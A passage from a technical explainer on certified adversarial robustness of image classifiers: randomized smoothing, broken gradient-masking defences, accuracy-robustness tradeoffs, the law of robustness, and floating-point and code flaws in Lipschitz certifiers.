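The same calculation gives a valid radius for every base classifier, however many jumps it has. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy of x to a given class. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz in x with constant 1/σ. The only condition is that the base classifier be measurable, which is true of any function that a computer can evaluate. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states the result in this form, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a short proof for σ = 1:

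1. Choose a direction and let u be the amount of noise in that direction. The slope of p in this direction is the average of u over all noisy copies, counting only those that the base classifier assigns to the class.
2. Among all base classifiers with the same p, this average is largest for one that assigns the class exactly where u is above some cutoff. Any other classifier could raise the average by giving up copies with a lower u in exchange for copies with a higher u.
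3. That worst case is a bare step along the chosen direction. Its slope is the height of the normal bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p).
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the slope of p divided by this same height, so it is at most 1.

With noise of standard deviation σ, all distances scale by σ and the constant becomes 1/σ.

The certified radius follows as it did for Lipschitz scores. Suppose the top class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂. If the input moves a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of the first share falls by at most d/σ and Φ⁻¹ of the second rises by at most d/σ. The runner-up therefore can't overtake while d is below

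R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and showed that no larger radius is possible if we know only p₁ and p₂. In practice they assume the worst case for the runner-up, p₂ = 1 − p₁, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

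A base classifier can be easy to fool even where its smoothed version has a large certified radius. Suppose the step function wrongly answers "no" between 1 and 1.001. An attacker can then change its decision at x = 1 by moving the input less than 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this error lowers the share of "yes" votes at x = 1 by only 0.08 percentage points, and the smoothed classifier's certified radius there is still 0.99. Random noise rarely lands in such small pockets of error, so they have little effect on the vote, but tests that use random noise are also likely to miss them. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't protect a system that runs the base classifier alone.

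### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 more and count how many are assigned to that class. From the count they calculate a lower bound on p₁ with 99.9% confidence, and they use this bound in the formula. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned to the top class, the radius in the example above falls by about 0.02. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

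The guarantee is statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance for each input that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5.

Making a decision without a certificate requires fewer samples. Using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. But the procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could move an input to where the vote is nearly tied. The procedure would then often abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's true decision would stay the same.

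The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Suppose a base classifier always gives the same answer, so its true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, that bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.81σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports that plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 48.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. The rate drops to zero because the largest radius that can be certified at this σ is 0.95.

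Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the noise also hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. All of these networks were trained on noisy images, because a network that has seen only clean ones may not recognise noisy copies. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reports that training on attacks against the smoothed classifier further raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, at a radius of 1, reduced certification abstentions from 29.5% to 5.8% of images.

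*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes. Smoothing leaves a flat boundary in place but shrinks a region that curves around its class. In an extreme case, one class fills a ball of radius 20 in 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and another class surrounds it. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 there, so nearly every noisy copy of even the ball's centre lands outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never outputs the inner class.

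### Results on ImageNet

Accuracy improves greatly when a separate network removes the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. For ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. The table compares this method with plain smoothing. The "unaltered" columns give the accuracy of the same smoothed classifier on unaltered images.

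| Euclidean radius | Plain smoothing (2019), certified | Unaltered | With diffusion denoising (2022), certified | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 44% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

(Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 and an accuracy of 57% for the radius of 2.0. With σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.9, so the result must come from a larger σ, and the table gives the accuracy for σ = 1.)

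These percentages are much higher than those of networks with a known Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 54.3% for denoised smoothing. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and need only one run of the network, while denoised smoothing ran both of its networks on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The radii are also modest. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

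*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) still called this method the state of the art. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. When the size of a change is measured by the sum of its absolute values, the paper reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

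That method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the input. This approximation can be inaccurate when the noise moves the input far enough, so the reported radii are guarantees for the network only if the method also bounds the error. Because the improvement is so large, this is worth checking before relying on the radii.

### Jumps as a defence

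Some researchers made classifiers discontinuous on purpose. Most attacks on a network whose weights are known follow a gradient, repeatedly changing the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A classifier that rounds its input first has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere, so such an attack has no direction to follow. Gradient descent on the error rate fails for the same reason.

Rounding doesn't move the boundary farther from the input. Suppose the running example rounds x down to a multiple of 0.01 before computing the score. The score is flat around x = 0.005, but an input at −0.001 rounds to −0.01 and gets a "no". The nearest error is still about 0.005 away. An attacker can find it by ignoring the rounding and following the slope of the original curve, or by trying nearby inputs.

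In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers who know the network's weights. Seven relied on gradients being missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claims for the other two, both of which used adversarial training.

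One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Athalye and colleagues kept this encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a continuous ramp when computing the gradient. For another defence, which stores colours with fewer levels, they used the straight-through estimator again, treating the rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient. An approximate gradient that is accurate enough for training a discontinuous network can also be accurate enough for attacking it.

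Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a more radical design, an activation function that keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the layer (0.9, 0.51, 0.50) becomes (0.9, 0.51, 0). If the last two numbers swap places, it becomes (0.9, 0, 0.51), and the next layer receives a very different input. They wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated".

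Xiao and colleagues argue that this design's jumps are dense in the input, so nearly any small change to an image crosses one. They argue that the jumps are sparse in the weights, roughly because a network has many more weights than input values, so gradient descent can still train it. They had little trouble training these networks, although training became slow when the layers kept a fifth of their numbers or fewer. In their tests, the networks withstood gradient-based attacks better than ReLU networks did.

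Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that a discontinuous classifier's loss near an image forms a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the current plateau, which is tiny, so they estimated the loss's average slope over 20,000 random perturbations of the image and followed that slope for 100 steps. Averaging over noise, which is also used to certify discontinuous classifiers, helps an attacker because it smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall trend.

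The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each value by up to about 8/255.

| Defence | Original claim | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

By comparison, adversarial training without either defence kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests, so adding jumps seems to have made adversarially trained networks less robust. For thermometer encoding, they explain that adversarial training needs strong attacks, and that the jumps weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to withstand better ones.

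Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they studied, even though the designers of nearly all of them had tried attacks adapted to their own defence. They concluded that the designers' tests were too weak, and that simple, well-known methods were enough to break the defences if someone fitted the attack to each one by hand. They also concluded that a defence needs a much stronger test before anyone can credit it with an improvement, but not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

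A defence that slows attacks can deter an attacker with little time or computing power. The attack on k-winners-take-all, for example, used about two million perturbed copies of each image, far more than an ordinary attack. But slowing attacks puts no lower limit on how small a successful change can be. Athalye and colleagues argue that one classifier is no more robust than another if its errors are just as close to the input, even if finding one takes ten seconds instead of one second.

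Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, random search may find errors that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change may still fail on some images. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because the list doesn't cover every way gradients can make an attack fail.

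### Does trainability make networks vulnerable?

Training and attacking a network use nearly the same calculation, except that training changes the weights to lower the loss and an attack changes the input to raise it. This similarity has led to the claim that differentiability makes networks both trainable and easy to attack. Nicholas Carlini put it this way in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

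This is largely right as a claim about how easily attackers find errors. Carlini contrasts neural networks with ordinary compiled programs, whose bugs people have to look for one by one because no gradient leads to them. K-winners-take-all also supports his claim. Xiao and colleagues used it to try to keep the gradient needed for training while destroying the one attackers use, but the network still followed a broad trend that an attacker could measure.

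But an attack doesn't need a differentiable classifier. Tramèr and colleagues report that attacks using only the final decision can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough. Differentiability also doesn't explain why the errors exist. Rounding the input removes the gradient but leaves the errors in place, and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues on nearby boundaries applies to any classifier, continuous or not. A smoothed classifier's vote probabilities, by contrast, are differentiable everywhere, and they give it a certified radius.

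Gradients also help defenders. Adversarial training uses them to find the errors it trains on, and anyone evaluating a defence can use them to look for flaws automatically. Carlini did this with a defence published at a leading computer security conference. On his sample of CIFAR-10 images, the published attack raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 100%, which suggested that the attack's gradient pointed the wrong way. He reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

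## Can a classifier be both accurate and smooth, and does training find one?

For the usual image datasets, a score can probably be both accurate and smooth enough to be robust, because the classes are far enough apart for a smooth score to separate them. Some researchers have concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict, because networks trained to be robust usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. Training rarely finds a score that stays smooth and accurate on new images, and the reasons for that are less clear.

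### A smooth score for separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, assume that every "yes" input is at least 2r away from every "no" input. They define the score

s(x) = (distance to the nearest "no" input − distance to the nearest "yes" input) / 2r,

with threshold 0.

1. If x moves a distance d, each of the two distances changes by at most d. Their difference changes by at most 2d and the score by at most d/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.
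2. At a "yes" input, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. At a "no" input it is at most −1.
3. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of at least r.

The classifier is therefore right on every input of either class, and its decision doesn't change within r of any of them. If the closest two inputs from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no score with margins of 1 can be less steep, because it has to change by 2 over that distance. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly notes that two training points of different classes very close together force a large Lipschitz constant on any classifier that fits both.

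Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. The last column gives r, half the smaller separation, divided by the size of change that attackers are usually allowed.

| Data | Usual attack size | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | r / attack size |
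|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images. Two of the three are copies of the same image with different labels, so no function can fit both. Restricted ImageNet also has a few such pairs.

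This kind of separation is easy to achieve, because a distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 only requires two images to differ by 54 steps of 1/255 in at least one of 3,072 values. The construction also works when the labels are meaningless. If no two images in a set are closer than 2r, the formula gives a score with Lipschitz constant 1/r that gets every label right, even if the labels were chosen by coin flips. So the existence of a smooth, accurate score on a finite set of images is little evidence that anyone could learn it.

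The formula also uses the distance to every member of a class, including images that nobody has collected. It can fail when distances are measured only to training images. Suppose an unseen cat is 0.25 from the nearest training dog and 0.30 from the nearest training cat. Both distances are compatible with the CIFAR-10 row of the table, but the formula would misclassify the cat as a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole population. They think close pairs are too rare to matter on these test sets, and as a proof of concept they built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

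They also reply to a well-known counterexample by Tsipras and colleagues, an artificial distribution on which every accurate classifier is easy to attack. It has one feature that usually equals the label and many weak features whose averages are r for one class and −r for the other. The weak features have Gaussian noise, so the classes overlap. The result also holds only for changes of at least 2r, enough to turn one class's averages into the other's. The table suggests that real attacks on images are much smaller.

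### Does continuity itself get in the way?

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, agree that the classes are separable but argue that continuity keeps a classifier from being both robust and accurate. They argue that the best robust classifier may be discontinuous, and that a continuous network can only approximate it badly.

Their argument relies partly on the fact that a uniform limit of continuous functions is always continuous. A sequence of functions converges uniformly if its worst error over all inputs shrinks to zero. So if the target jumps, larger and better-trained networks may approach it at each separate input, but each network will still have a large error at some input. Barati and colleagues call the smallest worst-case loss that a continuous function can achieve the continuity bias.

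The running example shows when this happens. As k grows, 1/(1 + exp(−kx)) approaches a step from 0 to 1 at every x except 0. But for any k, the function is only 0.525 at x = 0.1/k, where the step is already 1, and the gap between them approaches one half as x gets closer to 0. If no input lies within 0.1 of zero, the largest gap is about 0.00005 at k = 100 and keeps shrinking as k grows. The argument therefore applies only if inputs of the two classes come arbitrarily close to each other, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that they don't in these datasets.

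Even where the classes touch, the gap affects only the score, so an input that scores 0.525 is still classified correctly.

Requiring a continuous score doesn't rule out any decision rule with two labels. We can score each "yes" input by its distance from the nearest "no" input, and each "no" input by minus its distance from the nearest "yes" input. This score has Lipschitz constant 1, and comparing it with 0 reproduces the original decisions everywhere except possibly on the boundary. Its margin is the exact distance to the boundary. A lookup table full of jumps has such a score, and so does the best robust classifier. The score may be very hard to compute or learn, even though it is continuous.

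Barati and colleagues also prove a theorem about joining local classifiers into a global one. Suppose the boundary in each region is the set of zeros of a complex-analytic function (one that a power series describes around each point). The theorem states that a continuous classifier for the whole domain exists only if a single analytic function has exactly that boundary as its zeros, which can fail when the domain has holes. The distance score above doesn't need this condition. The proof divides each local function by the global score and requires the quotient to stay continuous and nonzero at the boundary, but an ordinary score need not meet that requirement. Yang and colleagues' score doesn't need the condition either, because it uses one formula for every input and so involves no joining.

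Barati and colleagues trained an analytic classifier on ordinary images with an extra "none of these" class, attacked it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and kept the adversarial examples that it assigned to the extra class. About nine in ten of the images assigned to that class were adversarial. They then trained one classifier on ordinary images, another on the adversarial examples they had kept, and a third on both.

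| Trained on | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion MNIST, ordinary | Fashion MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 89.0% | 0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial images | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

Switching between the two specialists, which is a discontinuous rule, beat the single classifier by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. In a further test with ordinary ReLU networks, the advantage of switching was statistically significant on all four MNIST-like datasets, but not when the target was the output of a random network, which is continuous.

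These results don't establish that continuity causes the difference. The method deliberately keeps the ordinary and adversarial images apart, and for separate finite sets a continuous function can do everything the switch does. Let a be the distance to the nearest ordinary image and b the distance to the nearest adversarial one. The blend

(b × first specialist + a × second specialist) / (a + b)

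is continuous if the specialists are, equals the first specialist on every ordinary image and equals the second on every adversarial one. So some continuous function has no disadvantage at all, and the measured one must come from the networks' limited size or from their training, which lasted five passes through the data. Two specialists also have twice the weights of one network, and each has an easier job.

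Barati and colleagues say that they couldn't isolate the effects of particular design choices and that the question remains open. They note that an attacker who knew about both specialists could probably fool both. The experiment failed at the first step on CIFAR-10 because their analytic classifier reached only 25% accuracy.

### Noisy labels and the number of parameters

A smooth score may exist but need more parameters than the network has. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels too well. With n training examples of d numbers each and p parameters, the constant must be of order at least

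√(nd/p).

The proof depends on a property of the inputs called isoperimetry. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states it, the probability that a score with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property when scaled to a typical length of about 1. Suppose each label is 0 or 1, chosen by coin flip. The argument, without constants and logarithms, goes as follows.

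1. A score that stays near its mean can't be 0 on a large share of inputs and 1 on another large share. At least one of these two sets has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit all the labels, about half of the n inputs have to land in that rare set. For one fixed score, the probability of this is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p bounded parameters behaves like a list of about exp(p) different scores.
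4. The chance that any score on the list fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with 470,000 parameters, nd/p is 100 and the law gives a Lipschitz constant of about 10, up to constants. Lowering this to about 1 would take about 47 million parameters, which is also the number of values in the stored training images that Yang and colleagues use to compute their score. The two results are therefore consistent. A smooth score exists, but a model much smaller than the training set can't represent it if the labels are noisy.

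The law depends on noise in the labels. If the input determines the label, the law gives no limit, and a single linear boundary may be enough. Even with noise, the limit applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which requires nε² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ). Here ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and δ is the allowed probability that the result fails. For n = 60,000 and δ = 1%, ε has to be at least 0.71. If the labels are −1 and 1 and the model fits them perfectly, at least 23% of them would have to be flipped at random. MNIST's labels are far less noisy than that, so the figure of 10 is better read as an indication of how size matters than as a proven bound for MNIST.

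The law also assumes that the parameters are of moderate size and that the score is a Lipschitz function of them. Bubeck and Sellke already allowed mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, for example one per class. Later papers loosen some of these assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers more varied mixtures, scores with several outputs, and dependent training examples. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case with weights of any size.

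Without isoperimetry, the bound is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary bounded inputs, which no longer depends on d. For the MNIST example this is about 0.35, too small to be a real restriction.

Nothing in the law implies that a large network will be smooth. It only removes one obstacle.

### Smooth on the training images, less so on new ones

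Yang and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, including TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the network's output changes near a training image. For each test image, they searched within the attack size of 0.031 for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the results. This estimate of local steepness can be too low.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Estimated steepness |
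|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

Adversarial training found a network that stays correct under attack on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. A network that couldn't represent a robust classifier would have failed on the training images too, so the main failure on this dataset is in generalising.

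Dropout narrowed the gap and made the TRADES networks smoother. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, the estimated steepness rose from 26 to 32, and accuracy under attack didn't improve. Yang and colleagues' claim that dropout lowered the steepness for all methods therefore doesn't quite match their own figures.

A robust boundary can need more data than an accurate one because it has to be in a particular place. Suppose "no" inputs fill the interval from −1 to −0.1 and "yes" inputs fill the interval from 0.1 to 1. Any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 makes no errors, but only a threshold at 0 still classifies every input correctly after any change smaller than 0.1. To locate 0, a learner has to see examples near the inner ends of both intervals. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses a two-dimensional version of this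 example in its proof, where the learner also has to find the correct angle for the boundary line.

The extra data needed for robustness grows with dimension in some settings. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 result that, for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, robust learning takes on the order of √d times as many examples as accurate learning when the attacker can change every input value slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and describes a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an unrealistic amount of data.

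### Gradient descent can prefer the fragile solution

More data wouldn't help if training tended to find fragile networks even when robust ones also fit the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this happens in certain settings for two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

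An example with 100 tight clusters of inputs shows the mechanism. Half the clusters are "yes" and half are "no", and their centres all lie at distance R from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. Two networks both score 1 at every "yes" centre and −1 at every "no" centre.

The first network has only two hidden units. One adds up the input's components along all the "yes" centres, the other does the same for the "no" centres, and the score is the "yes" unit minus the "no" unit. An attacker who starts at a "yes" centre can subtract a hundredth of every "yes" centre and add a hundredth of every "no" centre. The "yes" unit falls by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, the "no" unit rises by 0.5, and the score drops from 1 to 0. Because the centres are at right angles, the length of this change is only 0.01 × √100 × R, or 0.1R.

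The second network has one hidden unit per centre, each with a bias that keeps it off until the input is more than halfway to its centre. No change shorter than 0.5R can reduce the score to 0, so this network is five times as robust.

Gradient flow still favours networks like the first one. Once it has classified all the training points correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Earlier work showed that the weights then tend towards a solution that minimises the sum of squared weights subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training point. For the same margins, the second network's sum is at least 14 times the first's. Vardi and colleagues proved that, in their settings, every network satisfying the standard first-order conditions for this minimisation problem is non-robust, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky starting point.

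Their settings require training points that are nearly at right angles to one another. At most 784 directions can be exactly at right angles in MNIST's 784 dimensions, so its 60,000 images don't satisfy this. Clusters are a more realistic assumption, since each can contain many examples. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analysed gradient descent on clusters with orthogonal centres and proved that the hidden units do learn averages of the centres.

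Their remedy is to train with more detailed labels. If each example is labelled with its cluster instead of just "yes" or "no", a two-layer network learns the centres separately, and the classifier can then answer "yes" whenever the highest-scoring cluster is a "yes" cluster. In the example with 100 clusters, this puts the boundary halfway between centres, about 0.71R from each, and no classifier can do better. This method requires knowing the clusters. A dataset labelled "animal" or "vehicle" could be relabelled by species and model, but for many problems nobody knows the right subdivisions.

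### How steepness changes with training and size

Gradient flow's tendency to increase margins also makes scores steeper over time. Suppose the score is kx, with one "no" example at −1 and one "yes" example at 1, and k starts at 0. Under gradient flow on the logistic loss, k reaches 4.6 after 100 units of training time, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million. k never stops growing, but the margins grow in proportion and the boundary stays at 0, so the rising Lipschitz constant doesn't make the classifier less robust.

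Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models how an upper bound on a real network's Lipschitz constant changes during training, treating stochastic gradient descent as a random process in continuous time. In this model, the bound keeps growing without limit near convergence. Since such bounds can be very loose, the true constant may grow more slowly.

Larger networks can be smoother. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on MNIST. With ordinary training, the smaller network had an estimated steepness of 67 and 59.8% accuracy under attack, while the larger had an estimated steepness of 23 and 86.0% accuracy. The direction of this difference agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law, but two networks are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences in design.

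Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, varied the width more systematically and found double descent in both lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The bounds peak at about the width where the network can just fit its training data, then fall as it gets wider. A network with barely enough parameters has to bend sharply to pass through every point.

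### Do flat minima make the score smooth in the input?

A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change a little. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, which connects flatness to smoothness in the input. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) built on this connection.

Let W be the first layer's matrix and g the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's output Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has length |g|·|x|. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, whose length is at most |g| times W's largest singular value, ‖W‖. Therefore

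slope in the input ≤ ‖W‖ × (slope in W) / |x|.

If the network fits every label exactly under a squared loss, the curvature of the loss depends entirely on the score's slopes with respect to the weights, so these slopes are small at the training points when the minimum is flat. The inequality then implies that the score's slopes with respect to the input are also small there, provided that ‖W‖ is moderate and the inputs aren't close to zero. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, so Ma and Ying conclude that it tends to find scores that are smooth at the training inputs.

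In the two-layer model w₂·w₁·x, a flat minimum guarantees a gentle slope in the input, but a sharp minimum can have a gentle slope too. At x = 1, with a perfect fit, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². This is always at least twice the slope, |w₁w₂|, so a small sharpness means the slope is small too. But w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 100, w₂ = 0.01 give the same function, with slope 1, even though the sharpness is 2 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second.

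With cross-entropy, the loss can be flat in the parameters even when the classifier's score is steep in the input. In the running example, the curvature of the loss with respect to k for a "yes" input at x = 0.01 is x²·s(1 − s). This is 0.000025 for k = 1 and about 5,500 times smaller for k = 1,000, where the score is steeper, because the loss levels off once the classifier is confident.

The inequality also bounds the slope only at the training inputs, whereas an attacker moves away from them. In adversarial training, where the loss includes inputs near the training inputs, the two kinds of smoothness may compete. Barati and colleagues describe a result by Kanai and colleagues that smoothness of the adversarial loss in the parameters trades off against its flatness in the input. This tradeoff would help explain why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

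## Do the arguments hold for floating-point numbers and for text?

The guarantees in earlier sections assume exact real numbers. A computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after most operations, so the function it runs differs slightly from the one in the theorem. With text, the inputs are sentences, which are separate points, and continuity in the input has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure the distance between two sentences.

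### Rounding and the Lipschitz constant

Float32, a common number format, uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits. Its numbers are dense near zero and sparser farther from it, and around one million they are 1/16 apart.

In exact arithmetic, the function f(x) = (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, the computer rounds the sum in brackets to the nearest sixteenth. The input 0.0312 therefore gives 0 and the input 0.0313 gives 0.0625, so the output changes 625 times as much as the input.

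*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) concludes that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because the jumps that rounding causes don't shrink as two inputs get closer together. Strictly, the network does have one, because it has finitely many possible inputs, but in this example the constant is about 17 million, which is far too large to give a useful radius.

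### Estimating a layer's constant from below or above

A certificate can be false even before the network runs if the bound on L is too low. Programs have to approximate the largest singular value of a matrix M, often by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and computes how much M stretches the result. With each step, v turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Since M stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, the estimate approaches the true value from below and can make the bound on L too low.

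Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on each new matrix, squaring the largest singular value each time. After n steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the final matrix's largest singular value, and then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring.

Suppose M doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so the true value is 2. Power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives the following estimates.

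| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration happens to start from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1 forever.

Underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. If the estimates for ten layers are each 2% too low, their product is 18% too low and the radius is 22% too large. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which keeps its matrices orthogonal while using reduced precision to save computation. Whether its layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

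### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The program that issues certificates can also contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that the published code for GloRo, the method that adds a "no answer" class, could return Lipschitz constants that were far too small.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST network that had no robustness training. The GloRo code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. But for 8,682 of the certified images, they found a change within that radius that switched the network's decision. These certificates were wrong because the code didn't correctly implement the theorem behind GloRo, which was itself correct.

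They found two more flaws. The code certified exact ties between classes at any radius, although a tie has a margin of zero. Rounding could also make the code compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights, which implies that no change to the input could alter the decision.

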